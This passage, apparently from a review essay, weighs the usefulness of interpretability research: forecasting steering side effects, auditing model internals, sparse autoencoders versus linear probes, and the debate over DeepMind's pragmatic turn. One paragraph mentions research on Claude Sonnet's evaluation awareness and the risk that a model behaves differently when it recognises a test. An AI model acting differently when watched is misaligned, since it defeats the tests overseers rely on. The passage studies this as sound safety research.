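The relearning experiments offer only suggestive evidence on durability, because simpler choices of location were either competitive or untested.

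Forecasts have a clearer benefit when they predict side effects, because they can reduce the amount of testing needed. Checking 67 behaviours for each of 20 steering vectors, with 100 replies per behaviour, would take 134,000 replies. A forecast that reliably picked the ten most vulnerable behaviours for each vector would reduce this to 20,000. A company that has already steered its model many times can compile a list of easily changed behaviours from its own records, and such a list found the largest effects better than Ong and colleagues' propagation map did. The map would be more useful to someone starting with a new model, who has no such records.

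### Auditing

Interpretability could also be worth the effort for work that doesn't involve changing a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as a man. The translation is valid, but the model may have based the gender on the profession, and we can't tell from one output whether it did. Looking inside the model isn't enough by itself, because if all the doctors in the data are men, a neuron that responds to them could represent either being a doctor or being male. An auditor would have to test the neuron on other sentences.

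The value of auditing a model's internals depends on how often the audit finds serious faults that other tests miss. If such a fault would cost $10 million and audits find one in every hundred models, auditing is worth $100,000 per model. Studies of editing, pruning, unlearning and steering don't measure that rate, so poor results in those studies are weak evidence about the value of auditing.

Experiments on detection are more relevant, and they have favoured simple methods. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. They made fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this and parallel work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs looked promising for identifying spurious correlations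 and poor-quality data, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

A linear probe reads a model's activations, so its success is evidence for interpretability in a broad sense. The failures may also reflect the limits of SAEs more than the value of understanding a model. In an artificial test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. We can't judge how useful a correct account of the features would be from a tool that misses most of them.

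### The debate over the field's direction

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards safety problems on which it can measure progress with proxy tasks. The team recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes, and designing more complicated ones only when those fail.

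Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported this approach with an example from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers studied Claude Sonnet's evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested, and simple activation steering worked better than complex methods. The example supports Anthropic's case that looking inside models is useful for safety, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It also supports DeepMind's preference for simple tools.

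The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach for judging interpretability by chosen downstream metrics. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) also want researchers to study models as systems worth understanding, as well as use them as tools.

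The historical argument is a good reason not to judge basic research by next year's steering scores. But it applies equally to most basic research, so it isn't a reason to give interpretability more money or people than other AI safety work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* accepts that pursuing a more ambitious vision of SAEs can be reasonable, but argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it is unclear whether the field is making progress.

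Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many. They list its risks as including opportunity cost and false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding. They also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the critical failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which would give basic research a test that doesn't depend on immediate usefulness. Many current claims fall short because changing one feature affects several behaviours, or because several features seem to explain the same behaviour. In one case they cite, a refusal feature identified in chat data failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

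For interventions, this standard would require stating the expected result before steering or editing the model, then checking it on new cases, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their preregistered checks. The forecast would also have to outperform simple rules. Otherwise, a theory could meet the standard by correctly predicting that late layers steer best towards a particular word, which a rule based only on depth would also predict.
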